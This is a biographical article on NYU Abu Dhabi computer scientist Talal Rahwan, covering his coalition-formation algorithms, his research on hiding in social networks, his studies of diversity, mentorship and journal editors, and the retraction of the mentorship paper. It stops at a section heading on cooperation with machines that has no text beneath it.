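# Talal Rahwan: a professional biography, from multi-agent systems to computational social science

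## Who is Talal Rahwan, and what posts has he held?

Talal Rahwan is a computer scientist at New York University Abu Dhabi, NYU's campus in the United Arab Emirates. He became known for his work in multi-agent systems on algorithms that divide software agents into teams. He later turned to computational social science, and his recent work concerns scientists' careers, social media and how people interact with machines. He trained in Aleppo and Southampton, stayed at Southampton as a researcher for at least five years after his doctorate, and then moved to Abu Dhabi, where he has worked since.

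A multi-agent system is made up of several interacting programs or robots, called agents. Rahwan taught a course on these systems in Warsaw in 2012. *Cooperative Game Theory & its Application to Multi-Agent Systems*, PhD Open's summary of the course, describes agents as social, because they interact, and autonomous, because each controls its own behaviour in pursuit of its own goals. Some agents share their goals and others care only about their own reward, but both kinds can often do better by working together. Typical uses include networks of sensors and fleets of delivery vehicles.

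Computational social science is the study of human behaviour with large datasets, simulation and online experiments. Much of the mathematics of multi-agent systems carries over to it, although the problems differ. The designer of a multi-agent system usually knows each agent's goals, because somebody programmed them, and has to work out what the group should do. Computational social scientists start with records of what people did, such as millions of citations or friendship links, and try to explain why. *Coalition Structure Generation on Graphs* (Rahwan and Michalak, 2014) uses a network in which every node is an agent and every link is a communication channel or a relationship of trust. *Hiding Individuals and Communities in a Social Network* (Waniek, Michalak and colleagues, including Rahwan, 2016) uses networks of the same form, but the nodes are people, some of them users of Facebook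 and Twitter.

### Current post and laboratory

Rahwan is an associate professor of computer science at NYU Abu Dhabi and directs its Data Science and AI Lab, according to *Talal Rahwan*, his official biography on the university's site. He is also Global Network Associate Professor of Computer Science at the Courant Institute of Mathematical Sciences, NYU's institute for mathematics and computing in New York. "Global Network" titles, which many of his colleagues also hold, link Abu Dhabi faculty to a school elsewhere in the university. NYU Abu Dhabi's *Faculty and Researchers*, a list of the people behind the university's AI work, still listed both professorial titles in September 2026. Its laboratory directory, *Faculty Labs and Projects*, listed him as head of the lab in August.

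The lab uses computational methods to model, simulate and analyse social phenomena. Its subjects, according to NYU Abu Dhabi's page *Data Science and AI Lab*, include scientific collaborations, police checkpoints, transport patterns, energy consumption, the ethics of AI, interactions between humans and bots, and privacy from algorithms. The page also lists four team members besides Rahwan. One is Marcin Waniek, first author of the 2016 paper on hiding in social networks, who was then at the University of Warsaw.

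A second name for the group appeared in the press in 2026. Dolan (2026), in *TikTok disproportionately served anti-Democratic videos during the 2024 election, study finds*, attributed a study of TikTok's recommendations to the university's "AI and Society Lab" and gave the group's own web address. The university does not seem to have a formal unit of that name. NYU Abu Dhabi's *Centers and Labs Working on AI* lists the Data Science and AI Lab but no AI and Society Lab, and the wider directory does not list one either.

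The AI and Society Lab is most likely a joint team rather than a new name for Rahwan's laboratory. The TikTok study, *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026), has six authors. Rahwan was the corresponding author, but none of the other five is on his lab's list of members, which may be out of date. Yasir Zaki, the last author, heads a separate laboratory, the Communication Networks Lab, and Aaron Kaufman, another author, is a political scientist at the university. In *Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives*, a post of 8 May 2026, Zaki and two colleagues, one of them Rahwan, wrote simply of "our lab at NYU Abu Dhabi". They described a team of computer scientists, a political scientist and people with backgrounds in network systems, AI and experimental design. The post is among the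 contributions on *Talal Rahwan*, his profile on a Springer Nature site for researchers. This evidence fits a collaboration between Rahwan's group and Zaki's, though neither the university nor the authors have explained how the two labs relate.

### From Aleppo to Abu Dhabi

Rahwan earned a Bachelor of Engineering at the University of Aleppo in Syria. He studied in the Department of Information Technology and won the Al-Basel Presidential Award, which goes each year to the top student in each department at Syrian universities. He graduated in 2003, according to the German bookseller Schweitzer's catalogue entry for his published thesis. He then went to the School of Electronics and Computer Science at the University of Southampton in England on an Overseas Research Scholarship, and completed his doctorate there in 2007.

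He stayed at Southampton as a research fellow and then a senior research fellow. No source gives the date of his promotion, but he held the senior post by the summer of 2012, when PhD Open introduced him by that title to the students of his Warsaw course. He therefore worked at Southampton for at least five years after his doctorate. The university also gave him a Dean's award for early-career researchers.

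He next worked at the Masdar Institute of Science and Technology, which MIT Media Lab's *Iyad Rahwan* describes as an Abu Dhabi research university established in cooperation with MIT. It is unclear when he moved there. In May 2013 a recruitment notice on a mailing list for agent researchers, *Multiple PhD studentships* (2013), listed four Masdar faculty members active in multi-agent systems and algorithmic game theory. Talal Rahwan was not among them, although those were his fields. He was at Masdar by October 2014, according to the paper with Michalak.

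Neither document is conclusive, because a notice of that kind can leave out a newcomer and authors sometimes update their affiliations when they revise a paper online. But a 2015 survey of coalition algorithms by Rahwan and his co-authors also lists him at Masdar. It is safe to say that he arrived between mid-2012 and 2015, probably between May 2013 and October 2014.

He was still there in August 2016, at the time of the paper with Waniek. In *Ethnic Diversity Increases Scientific Impact* (March 2018), AlShebli, Rahwan and Woon gave their address as "Masdar Institute, Khalifa University of Science and Technology". Masdar had by then become part of Khalifa University, another institution in Abu Dhabi, so the longer address does not mark a change of job. The three authors thanked Kinga Makovi, a sociologist now at NYU Abu Dhabi, for suggesting one of their statistical methods, and she later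 became one of Rahwan's co-authors.

In *Postdoc job*, Rahwan (2019) introduced himself to the agents mailing list on 17 February 2019 as an associate professor at New York University (NYU). He therefore moved to NYU between March 2018 and February 2019, or perhaps a little earlier, since the affiliation on a paper can lag behind a move. He has held the same rank ever since.

That message also shows that he had changed fields by the time he sent it. Rahwan wrote, in the past tense, that he had "worked for over a decade on multi-agent systems", and asked whether he could advertise two positions in data science and computational social science to people with that background. The topics were network science, the ethics of AI and automation, social media analysis, teamwork and online controlled experiments. The skills he listed as useful included causal inference, building online tools and agent-based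 simulation, the only one that came directly from his old field.

His later record supports this. NYU Abu Dhabi's *Publications* page lists thirteen selected papers of his from 2018 to 2023, none of them about coalitions of agents. Its *News* page, which lists press coverage of his research, runs from a January 2018 article on how to hide within a social network to the TikTok stories of May 2026. Neither page indicates that he spent his first decade designing algorithms for software agents.

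### Two early honours

Both honours his biographies cite date from his years at Southampton. The British Computer Society, the UK's professional body for computing, gives its Distinguished Dissertation Award each year to the doctoral thesis it judges the best in British computer science. Rahwan received it for his thesis on how agents form coalitions. PhD Open dates the award to 2007, the year he finished his doctorate. The society's publishing company released the thesis as a book.

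The other honour is a place among "AI's 10 to Watch", a list of early-career researchers in the magazine *IEEE Intelligent Systems*. The magazine belongs to the IEEE Computer Society, an international association of computing professionals, so his biographies credit the society with the choice. Harvard's *Computer scientist Yiling Chen named among "AI's 10 to Watch"*, a notice about another winner from the same round, describes the procedure. Senior researchers in universities and industry nominate candidates, and every two years a committee from the magazine's advisory and editorial boards picks ten. Some accounts date the honour to 2010 and others to 2011 because the selection took place in 2010 and the list came out in the January/February 2011 issue.

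The magazine was looking for people "who promise to be the leaders of the field", so the two editorial boards that chose the ten from a pool of nominees were making a forecast. NYU Abu Dhabi is generous in calling them the "most promising young AI scientists in the world", but the selection is still a real distinction, because senior people in the field had to nominate Rahwan.

Both honours are for work from the first half of his career. When the magazine chose him, he had published in artificial intelligence conferences and journals, and his 2012 biography still listed only those. His current biography gives *Nature* and *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, as examples of where he has published.

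### The other Rahwan

Rahwan's elder brother, Iyad Rahwan, is also a computer scientist from Aleppo who worked at the Masdar Institute and studies how people and machines behave together. Iyad is better known in public debate about AI, and readers can easily credit one brother with the other's work.

Their career records are fairly easy to tell apart. Iyad earned his doctorate in information systems at the University of Melbourne in 2005, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Iyad Rahwan*. He then taught at the British University in Dubai, rose from assistant to associate professor at Masdar and moved to the MIT Media Lab. He now leads the Center for Humans and Machines at the Max Planck Institute in Berlin. Talal has never held a post at MIT or the Max Planck Institute, as far as his biographies and papers show, and Iyad has none at NYU Abu Dhabi.

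Iyad is most famous for leading the Moral Machine. He writes in *Scientific Work* that the project collected 100 million decisions from people around the world about the ethics of self-driving vehicles. Talal is not an author of the 2018 *Nature* paper that reported the results, or of "Machine behaviour", a 2019 *Nature* article in which Iyad and many colleagues proposed studying AI systems much as scientists study animals and people.

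Co-authors are a poor guide to which brother wrote a paper. The psychologist Jean-François Bonnefon has published with both Talal and Iyad. Bedoor AlShebli and Wei Lee Woon wrote the 2018 diversity paper with Talal, and each appears on other papers from that year with Iyad. A citation to "Rahwan" therefore needs the initial to identify which brother is meant. The brothers also co-wrote at least one paper, a 2019 experiment in *Nature Machine Intelligence* on whether people cooperate less with a machine when they know it is one.

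Quotations in the press need the same care. The National's *AI can change the world, but humans must remain 'in charge'* (2025) reported the views of a "Prof Rahwan" who compared the regulation of AI to seat belts and speed limits. This was Iyad, who was visiting from Berlin and spoke at a conference at NYU Abu Dhabi, Talal's own university. Iyad also discussed the growing concentration of power in AI in the Max Planck Society's *AI has become a major force shaping our world* in late 2026, as a member of the panel behind AI100, a long-running series of expert reports on the state of the field. Talal's public remarks are fewer and mostly concern particular studies. His comments to Dolan on the TikTok work are typical. He explained why the platform made a good test case and cautioned that the team had measured "exposure, not persuasion".

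## What did his work on coalitions of agents solve?

A coalition is a group of agents that work together, and its value is a number that measures how well the group does. To divide agents into the best possible teams, a system has to calculate the value of every possible coalition and then find the division with the highest total. In *Algorithms for Coalition Formation in Multi-Agent Systems* (2007), the thesis that won him the dissertation award, Rahwan developed a new algorithm for each step. His supervisor was Nicholas Jennings, a professor in Southampton's School of Electronics and Computer Science. Rahwan took his definition of an agent from a 1995 paper by Jennings and Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist who later worked with him on coalitions while at the University of Oxford.

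Rahwan set aside a third step, sharing a coalition's reward among its members. That step matters most when agents are selfish because, according to PhD Open's summary of his Warsaw course, each agent then needs an incentive to join. He mainly assumed cooperative agents, which accept whatever division is best for the whole system.

### Sharing out the calculation

A set of n agents has 2^n − 1 possible coalitions, since each agent is either in or out and the empty group does not count. Five agents can form 31 coalitions, and 25 can form 33,554,431. If one agent calculates the value of every coalition, the others sit idle, and the whole system fails if that agent does. In 2007 the only published method for distributing the work was by Onn Shehory and Sarit Kraus. Each agent lists all the coalitions it could belong to, then contacts other agents one at a time and commits to valuing some of the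 coalitions that include them both. Agents learn little about what the others have agreed among themselves, so several often value the same coalition.

Rahwan replaced the negotiation with a rule that each agent can apply on its own. The agents rank themselves by identification number and use the same ordered list of coalitions for each size. Each agent values the block of each list that matches its rank. Six agents, for example, can form 15 pairs, so each agent values two pairs and the first three agents value one more each. They can form 20 triples, so each agent values three, and the fourth and fifth agents value the two left over. Across all sizes, three agents value 11 coalitions each and three value 10 each, which covers all 63. An agent can use Pascal's triangle to work out which coalition is at any position in a list, so it never has to store the list. Dividing the coalitions size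 by size also evens out the work, because larger coalitions usually take longer to value.

Rahwan simulated both methods with 10 to 25 agents. At 25 agents, Shehory and Kraus's method led to an average of about 383 million redundant calculations, and the agents sent each other about 1.15 billion bytes to settle their shares. Under Rahwan's rule, both figures were zero. Each agent needed 4 bytes of memory to hold its current coalition, compared with about 67 million bytes for its full list under the older method. The time spent dividing up the work fell from 109 seconds to 0.02 seconds.

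The negotiation prevented almost no redundant calculations in these tests. If all 25 agents had skipped it and valued every coalition they belonged to, they would have made about 386 million redundant calculations, less than 1% more than they made with it.

The figure of zero bytes is for dividing the work, not reporting the results, and it holds only if all the agents run at the same speed. Otherwise, each agent has to time itself on a test task and send the result to the others so that faster agents can take on more work. Rahwan also assumed that agents report their calculations honestly. To give selfish agents less reason to lie, he suggested assigning each one only coalitions to which it does not belong, but he left this for future work.

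### Finding the best division

A coalition structure divides all the agents into coalitions so that each agent belongs to exactly one. Its value is the sum of the values of its coalitions. Coalition structure generation is the problem of finding the structure with the highest value. As agents are added, the number of structures grows much faster than the number of coalitions. With 20 agents, there are about a million possible coalitions but 51,724,158,235,372 structures.

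The best methods in 2007 had opposite weaknesses. Dynamic programming, which builds up the answer from smaller groups of agents, always found the best structure but gave no answer until it finished. Anytime algorithms return a usable answer even if someone stops them early, and improve it the longer they run, but their guarantees were weak. The leading one, by Tuomas Sandholm and colleagues, could not guarantee more than half of the best possible value until it searched every structure.

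Rahwan's alternative was an anytime algorithm that could skip most of the search. He published it with Jennings, Sarvapali Ramchurn, Viet Dung Dang and Andrea Giovannucci. The algorithm groups structures by the sizes of their coalitions. Each group corresponds to an integer partition, which is a way of writing the number of agents as a sum of whole numbers. With 24 agents there are about 446 quadrillion structures but only 1,575 groups. The algorithm then proceeds as follows:

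1. It reads all the coalition values once and notes the highest value at each size. In the same pass it evaluates every structure made of one or two coalitions, and the structure in which every agent is alone.
2. It gives each group a ceiling by adding up the highest values at the sizes concerned. No structure in the group can be worth more than this.
3. It discards every group whose ceiling is below the value of the best structure found so far.
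4. It searches the remaining groups, starting with the highest ceiling, by a method called branch and bound. This means building each structure one coalition at a time and abandoning it as soon as even the highest values at the remaining sizes could not bring it up to the best total so far.

In the first pass, the program can check structures of two coalitions with very little computation. The fixed ordering puts a coalition and the coalition of all the other agents at opposite ends of their lists, so the program can read from both ends and add the values as it goes.

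An example with four agents shows how the algorithm saves work. Suppose the coalitions have these values:

- Single agents: {1} 30, {2} 25, {3} 20, {4} 28
- Pairs: {1,2} 60, {1,3} 50, {1,4} 52, {2,3} 58, {2,4} 55, {3,4} 80
- Triples: {1,2,3} 95, {1,2,4} 100, {1,3,4} 110, {2,3,4} 120
- All four agents: 140

There are 15 structures in five size groups, and the first pass covers nine of them.

| Sizes of the coalitions | Structures | Ceiling | Best structure found in the first pass |
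|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 140 | {1,2,3,4} = 140 |
| 3 + 1 | 4 | 120 + 30 = 150 | {2,3,4}, {1} = 150 |
| 2 + 2 | 3 | 80 + 80 = 160 | {1,2}, {3,4} = 140 |
| 2 + 1 + 1 | 6 | 80 + 30 + 30 = 140 | none examined |
| 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 | 1 | 4 × 30 = 120 | all alone = 103 |

Only the group with one pair and two single agents is left. Its ceiling is 140, so none of its six structures can reach 150, and the algorithm stops without examining them. The best structure in the group is worth only 135, but the ceiling is higher because it counts agent 1's value of 30 twice. Such an overestimate can waste time, but it can never make the algorithm discard the best structure.

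If the best total after the first pass had been 139, the algorithm would have had to search this group. In a structure that starts with agent 2 alone, that agent contributes 25, another single agent can add at most 30, and a pair can add at most 80. The total can't exceed 135, which is below 139, so branch and bound drops all structures with that start together.

Rahwan tested the algorithm on four kinds of randomly generated values. The hardest were normally distributed, with most values close to the average, because few groups could then be ruled out early. Even on these, it solved problems of 27 agents in 1.3 hours. He estimated that dynamic programming, the fastest rival, would take about two months. With 21 agents, his algorithm could guarantee at least 91.83% of the best possible value right after the first pass, while earlier anytime algorithms could guarantee only 9.52%.

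Rahwan's comparison of his algorithm with dynamic programming is inexact. In his abstract he reports that his algorithm took under 90 minutes for 30 agents and dynamic programming about two months, but in his results chapter he gives those times for 27 agents. The chapter is almost certainly right, because each extra agent roughly triples the running time of dynamic programming, which would have needed nearly five years for 30. The two-month figure is also an estimate, since he ran dynamic programming only up to 20 agents and extrapolated from there.

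Later figures suggest that the two-month estimate was too high. In the survey *Coalition structure generation*, Rahwan, Michalak and colleagues (2015) reported that dynamic programming takes hours to divide 30 agents on a modern desktop computer. Faster hardware can explain only part of the difference, so a slow program probably accounted for much of the 2007 estimate. Rahwan's own algorithm had also become much faster and by then took seconds for 30 agents, so it was still far faster than dynamic programming.

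### Combining the two methods

Rahwan ended his thesis with a plan to combine his algorithm with dynamic programming. He carried it out over the following years, first with Jennings and then also with Tomasz Michalak, a computer scientist who in 2015 was at both Oxford and the University of Warsaw. Michalak later joined him in studying social networks. Michalak and Rahwan published the final version of the algorithm in *A Hybrid Exact Algorithm for Complete Set Partitioning* (2015), with Wooldridge, Jennings and Edith Elkind, also of Oxford. The two contributed equally to that article and to the survey.

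Dynamic programming starts with small coalitions. It checks whether the members of each one are worth more together or split in two, and stores the higher value to use when it evaluates larger coalitions. In the example above, agents 1 and 4 are worth 52 as a pair but 30 + 28 = 58 apart, so the algorithm stores 58. When it reaches all four agents, it compares their joint value of 140 with the values of the seven ways to split them in two, and finds that the highest is 30 + 120 = 150.

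This method takes a predictable amount of time, whatever the values are. The speed of integer-partition search depends heavily on the values, and Michalak and colleagues describe a case in which it has to examine every structure. Suppose that {1}, {1,2}, {1,2,3} and so on are each worth 1, and every other coalition is worth nothing. Agent 1 can be in only one coalition in each structure, so no structure is worth more than 1. But the highest value at every size is 1, so a group of structures with five coalitions has a ceiling of 5. No ceiling falls below the best total, so the algorithm cannot discard any structures.

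Rahwan and his co-authors first improved dynamic programming itself, which can reach the same structure by several routes. For instance, it can arrive at {1}, {2}, {3,4} by splitting off agent 1 and then agent 2, by doing so in the opposite order, or by first dividing the agents into two pairs. Since one route is enough, they could keep only about a third of the splits and still reach every structure, and they proved that no smaller set would do.

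The hybrid, called ODP-IP, runs a modified form of this method alongside integer-partition search and passes results between them. Once dynamic programming has stored 58 for agents 1 and 4, the search can use that figure instead of 52. When it examines {1,4}, {2,3}, it also covers {1}, {4}, {2,3}, so it can search several size groups at once. ODP-IP keeps the time limit of dynamic programming and the early answers of integer-partition search. It was faster than either method alone in every test, and with 25 agents it was sometimes ten to a hundred times faster. It uses two processors where the others use one, but that could at most double its speed.

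In theory, an algorithm by Andreas Björklund and colleagues scales better, because its running time should only double with each extra agent. But the theory counts each multiplication as a single step, and the algorithm multiplies numbers hundreds of digits long. When Michalak and Rahwan's team programmed it, they found it would need more than five months for 15 agents. Their own algorithm took a hundredth of a second on the hardest problem of that size.

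Rahwan and Michalak also applied the combination to agents in a network, where a coalition can form only if links connect all its members. Their hybrid again clearly beat both of its parts, but only when the coalition values had certain properties.

### What remains hard

ODP-IP takes seconds for 30 agents, but Rahwan and colleagues thought it unlikely to solve problems with 40 or more. Any algorithm that guarantees the best answer has to read the values of all 2^n − 1 possible coalitions of n agents, since any one it skipped could change the result. That is about a billion values for 30 agents and more than a trillion for 40. Rahwan calculated in his thesis that just listing the coalitions of 40 agents would take 5,120 gigabytes. Systems with thousands of agents have to use faster methods that don't guarantee the best answer.

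The algorithms for finding the best structure also take the coalition values as given. In practice, working out even one value can be hard, as when several delivery companies want to know how much they would save by sharing their routes. The main algorithms further assume that a coalition's value does not depend on how the other agents organise themselves, which is false when coalitions compete for the same resources. In the most general case, knowing the value of one structure then doesn't help to predict the value of any other, so an algorithm has to check them all. Rahwan and his co-authors adapted integer-partition search to two more manageable cases, one in which a merger between two coalitions never harms the others and one in which it never helps them.

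The 2015 survey mentions possible uses in sensor networks, bulk buying and wind power, but describes the problem as an abstraction that "only serves as a first step" towards real systems. In his thesis, Rahwan ran his tests on random values, which show how fast an algorithm runs but not how much a working system would gain from better teams.

In their survey, Rahwan and his co-authors wrote that they believed ODP-IP, their own algorithm, was the fastest exact anytime algorithm at the time. Other researchers still described it in similar terms several years later. Researchers now group it with two newer algorithms, ODSS (2020) and BOSS (2021), as the fastest exact methods, though ODP-IP performs poorly on certain kinds of input. Both newer algorithms combine Rahwan's integer-partition search with a version of dynamic programming that he and Jennings published in 2008.

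## How did he move from game theory to data about people?

Rahwan changed subject gradually. The final version of his main coalition algorithm came out in 2015, followed in 2016 by a paper on hiding in social networks and in 2018 by his first study of scientists' collaborations. His biographies do not explain the change, but his papers show its order and who worked with him at each stage.

### Hiding in a social network

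Social network analysis is a set of methods for finding important people and close-knit groups from records of who is connected to whom. In a 2016 preprint, which *Nature Human Behaviour* published in 2018, Marcin Waniek and colleagues asked whether people could escape these methods by changing their own connections, and whether an important person could do so without losing influence. Waniek's three co-authors, Rahwan, Michalak and Wooldridge, had already worked together on coalitions. Waniek later joined Rahwan's lab as a research associate.

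The authors considered three standard measures of importance. Degree is the number of direct connections a person has. Closeness depends on the person's average distance from everyone else, counted in links. Betweenness depends on how many of the shortest routes between other people pass through the person. Working out how best to reduce degree with a limited number of changes is easy. They proved that the same problem is NP-complete for closeness and betweenness, and that recovering lost influence afterwards is NP-complete too. Nobody knows a fast method that solves every case of an NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

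But the authors found that a few changes among someone's immediate contacts could be surprisingly effective, even if they were not the best possible disguise. In the network of the 11 September hijackers, such changes were enough to disguise Mohamed Atta's leading position. Groups could also become harder to detect if their members coordinated their changes. The authors thought the findings could help ordinary people protect their privacy and help investigators understand how suspects avoid detection. The findings concern only the analysis of connections, so a person who drops in a ranking based on connections may still stand out in other records, such as messages or payments.

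This was still computer science of a kind Rahwan knew well. He and his co-authors defined an optimisation problem, proved how hard it was to solve and tested a practical method on real and artificial networks. The nodes stood for people, but they did not study how anyone behaved. Rahwan's coalition algorithms were designed to find exact answers, whereas here he and his co-authors wanted a rule simple enough for an average Facebook user to follow.

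He continued the privacy research after taking up other subjects. *Human intuition as a defense against attribute inference* (2023) cites a 2017 paper on covert networks, which he and the same three colleagues presented at a conference on agents and multi-agent systems. It also cites a 2022 paper he wrote with Waniek and Walid Magdy on hiding opinions, rather than connections, from machine learning.

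### Ethnic diversity in research teams

Bedoor AlShebli, a computational social scientist, has been Rahwan's main partner in studying scientists. They seem to have started working together at the Masdar Institute, where they wrote the 2018 study of ethnic diversity with Wei Lee Woon. It is the earliest joint paper on either of their publication lists. By August 2019 AlShebli was also at NYU Abu Dhabi. That year she and Rahwan also published "A measure of added value in groups" with Michalak, Wooldridge and Oskar Skibski, according to NYU Abu Dhabi's list of AlShebli's papers. It appeared in a journal on autonomous systems, so Rahwan was still publishing in his old field and with old collaborators.

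For the diversity study, AlShebli and colleagues used Microsoft Academic Graph, a large database of publications and citations. They took about a million multi-author papers from 24 subfields of science and used software to infer the authors' ethnicities from their names. They scored each paper by the chance that two authors picked at random would have different ethnicities, with the same author allowed to be picked twice. A paper with three authors from one group and one from another scores 0.375, while one with four authors from four groups scores 0.75. They scored diversity of gender, discipline, affiliation and academic age (the number of years since a scientist's first publication) in the same way. They also scored each scientist's whole set of collaborators.

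Of the five types of diversity, ethnic diversity had the strongest relationship with citations. Across the subfields, the correlation between papers' average ethnic diversity and their average citations over five years was 0.77, where 1 is a perfect correlation. But the comparison covers only 24 subfields, which differ in many other ways. For example, a subfield that attracts people from many countries may also have longer reference lists, which would raise citations for all its papers.

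The authors therefore compared individual papers too, using coarsened exact matching, a method Kinga Makovi had suggested. They grouped papers that were similar in year, number of authors, field, rank of the authors' institutions and the authors' earlier citations, then compared the most and least diverse papers within each group. In the preprint, the most diverse tenth of papers received about 12% more citations than the least diverse tenth. The gap between scientists with the most and least diverse collaborators was 55%. However, the comparison of scientists did not account for their earlier citations, so some of that gap may exist because successful scientists attract collaborators from around the world.

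When the authors shuffled ethnicities at random among the scientists and left everything else unchanged, the relationship between ethnic diversity and citations weakened. Team size alone cannot explain this result, even if larger teams are both more diverse and more cited, because the shuffled papers had the same number of authors. But the shuffling also separated ethnicity from anything that tends to go with it, such as the country where a scientist trained, so it does not show that ethnicity itself made the difference.

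Data like these show associations, not causes, because nobody assigned the scientists to their teams. Matching can make two groups similar in their recorded characteristics, but they may still differ in talent, ambition, funding or personal contacts. The preprint's title, "Ethnic Diversity Increases Scientific Impact", described the relationship as causal, and the authors advised recruiters to "always strive to encourage and promote ethnic diversity". *Nature Communications* published the paper under a more cautious title, "The preeminence of ethnic diversity in scientific collaboration".

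### The mentorship paper and its retraction

AlShebli and Rahwan next studied whether young scientists do better later if they have worked with successful older ones. Makovi, by then an assistant professor of social research and public policy at NYU Abu Dhabi, joined them as an author. They published a preprint, *The Impact of Informal Mentorship in Academic Collaborations* (AlShebli, Makovi and Rahwan, 2019), and a revised version in *Nature Communications* in November 2020. They retracted the article a month later.

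Publication databases do not record who mentored whom, so the preprint used co-authorship as a stand-in. It counted scientists as junior for the first seven years after their first publication and as senior after that. It classed a junior and a senior scientist as protégé and mentor if they had written a paper together and shared a discipline and an American institution. It covered 2.5 million such pairs.

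They measured the quality of mentorship in two ways: how often other researchers had cited the mentors before the collaboration, and how many collaborators the mentors had. The outcome was the average number of citations to papers that the protégé wrote without any of the mentors after the junior years. They ranked protégés by mentorship quality, divided them into fifths and compared similar protégés in neighbouring fifths. Protégés with more highly cited mentors later received up to 36% more citations. The mentors' number of collaborators made a difference of at most 7%.

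Rahwan and his coauthors then compared protégés who had female mentors with similar protégés who had none. Those with female mentors later received fewer citations, up to 35% fewer in some groups. Senior women also received 18% fewer citations on papers written with junior women than on those written with comparable junior men. For senior men, the difference was not significant. They concluded in the preprint that policies encouraging women to mentor women could hold back the careers of women who stay in science.

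The journal's reviewers raised most of the objections that later led to the retraction. Times Higher Education's *Nature Communications blasted for paper knocking female mentors* (2020) quoted the report of one reviewer, who objected that scientists become co-authors for many reasons besides mentoring. Another called the label "informal mentorship" unjustified and asked the authors to remove all causal language. The same reviewer suggested that prominent scientists might choose to work with the most talented juniors, who would have done well anyway.

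The authors made large changes. They repeated the analysis on a newer version of the database, with 222 million papers instead of 130 million, and left out papers with more than 20 authors. They had claimed a "causal effect" in the preprint, but the new title referred only to an "association". To test whether talent explained the results, they also matched protégés by the success of the mentors they published with in their first year, since one of those mentors had probably chosen them. The main results largely held, but this matching accounts for talent only if mentors of similar standing choose juniors of similar ability.

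Rahwan and his colleagues also surveyed 2,000 of the protégés to find out whether their senior co-authors had mentored them. Of the 167 who replied, 95% said the co-author had given them advice on at least one of five career skills. That is some evidence of mentoring, but only about 8% of those contacted replied, and people with a helpful mentor may have been more willing to answer. The survey also could not show that a mentor's citations are a good measure of the quality of the mentoring.

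The published article still suggested, as a lesson for policy, that women who stay in science might have more impact if their mentors were men. It appeared on 17 November 2020, and two days later the journal announced a priority investigation (Retraction Watch (2020), in *Nature Communications looking into paper on mentorship after strong negative reaction*). Many scientists made the same point as the reviewers. The European Molecular Biology Laboratory objected, in its *Statement on recent paper on mentorships in academia*, that co-authors from different labs typically discuss the project at hand, not anyone's career. Lana Garmire, a computational biologist at the University of Michigan, also criticised the authors for equating co-authorship with mentorship (Garmire (2021), in *Mentorship is not co-authorship*).

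Other critics rejected the interpretation of the citations. Lara Mahal, a chemist at the University of Alberta, said in comments published by Inside Higher Ed that the article took a known citation bias against women and used it to undermine them as mentors. If researchers cite women's papers less than equally good papers by men, a citation gap is weak evidence of how well women mentor. The sample also included only protégés who stayed in science. If female mentors help more women to stay, including some who publish less-cited work, the average for their protégés could fall without the mentors having harmed anyone's career.

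The authors defended the article in a joint statement, which AlShebli sent to Inside Higher Ed. They said female mentors were "indispensable" for keeping women in science, and that they had said so in the paper. Their findings concerned a separate aim, increasing women's long-term impact. They also welcomed the journal's review.

Three independent experts then supported the criticism of co-authorship as a measure of mentorship, and added that the authors had not validated their measures of mentorship quality. All three authors agreed to the retraction on 21 December 2020. In *Retraction Note* (AlShebli, Makovi and Rahwan, 2020), they accepted that findings about co-authorship could not be extended to mentorship and expressed "deep regret" for the pain the article had caused. But they still believed that their key findings about co-authorship were valid. The note does not mention fraud or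 mistakes in the calculations, although some readers had found implausible values in the data, such as mentors with impossibly long careers.

It is unclear whether the authors or the journal led the retraction. The note is in the authors' own words, but it followed the journal's investigation. Retraction Watch's *Nature Communications retracts much-criticized paper on mentorship* (2020) quotes an editorial in which the editors denied that discomfort with the findings was enough for a retraction and said that "the conclusions turned out not to be supported". Times Higher Education's *Nature Communications retracts criticised paper on female mentors* (2020) reports that the journal also introduced new guidelines for social science studies.

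Some critics did not want a retraction. Mahal preferred to leave the article in place and attach an analysis of its flaws. In *Authors retract the Nature Communications paper on female mentors* (2021), a blogger who signs as Jessica on a Columbia University statistics site objected to the causal claims and the loose use of "mentorship". But Jessica thought a warning would have been enough, because readers could see what the authors had measured. Careful readers of the methods could see this, but the policy advice was much easier to misread because it relied on the word "mentorship" rather than on what the authors had counted.

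### Journal editors and early careers

Rahwan and AlShebli kept working together after the retraction. In 2023 they and Fengyuan Liu, a PhD student in Rahwan's lab, published two papers on inequality in academic publishing. The first used a much more direct measure than the mentorship paper, because journals print the names of their editors.

For *Gender inequality and self-publication are common among academic editors* (Liu, Holme and colleagues, 2023), the team collected 173,000 editorial pages from the publisher Elsevier. The pages listed 103,000 editors of 1,167 journals, and software inferred the gender of 81,000 of them. Women made up 26% of scientists in the wider database, but only 14% of editors and 8% of editors-in-chief. For five decades, women's share of editors stayed at about half their share of scientists, even as both rose.

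To look for an explanation, the authors ran 50 simulations in which they replaced each editor with a randomly chosen scientist of the same discipline and academic age and a similar record of papers and citations. The simulated boards had about as few women as the real ones, so differences in career length and research output could account for the gap among ordinary editors. Women were scarcer among real editors-in-chief than in the simulations, so those differences could not account for the gap at that level.

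A match between the real and simulated boards does not rule out bias, because bias may already have affected who built a long career and a strong record. *Psychology needs more diversity at the level of Editor-in-Chief* makes this argument about editors-in-chief and cites Liu's other 2023 paper as evidence of barriers earlier in a career. That paper, written with Rahwan and AlShebli for *PNAS*, reported that non-White scientists sit on fewer editorial boards, wait longer during review and receive fewer citations. Those gaps are also associations, and by themselves they do not show how much the decisions of editors and reviewers contribute to them.

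Liu and colleagues also found that 12% of editors published at least a fifth of their papers in their own journals, and 6% published at least a third. Editors are usually specialists in their journal's subject and might have sent it the same papers anyway, so high rates alone do not prove favouritism. A more suggestive finding is that men increased their rate of publication in a journal more than women did soon after becoming its editor.

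In 2025 Rahwan returned to scientists' early careers in a *PNAS* paper with Duan, AlShebli and others, "Postdoc publications and citations link to academic retention and faculty success". It links researchers' output as postdocs, in the temporary posts that often follow a doctorate, to whether they stay in academia and how they fare as faculty. As with the mentorship paper, the link could partly reflect ability or resources that helped the same people at both stages. *The independence paradox in scientific careers*, first posted in 2024, cites the *PNAS* paper alongside research on mentorship and early co-authorship with leading scientists.

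## What has he found and said about AI's effects on people?

Besides studying scientists, Rahwan has run experiments on how people cooperate with machines and has audited what social media algorithms recommend. He began the cooperation experiments with his brother Iyad and continued them with Makovi. His main partner in the audits is Yasir Zaki, of the Communication Networks Lab.

### Cooperation with machines

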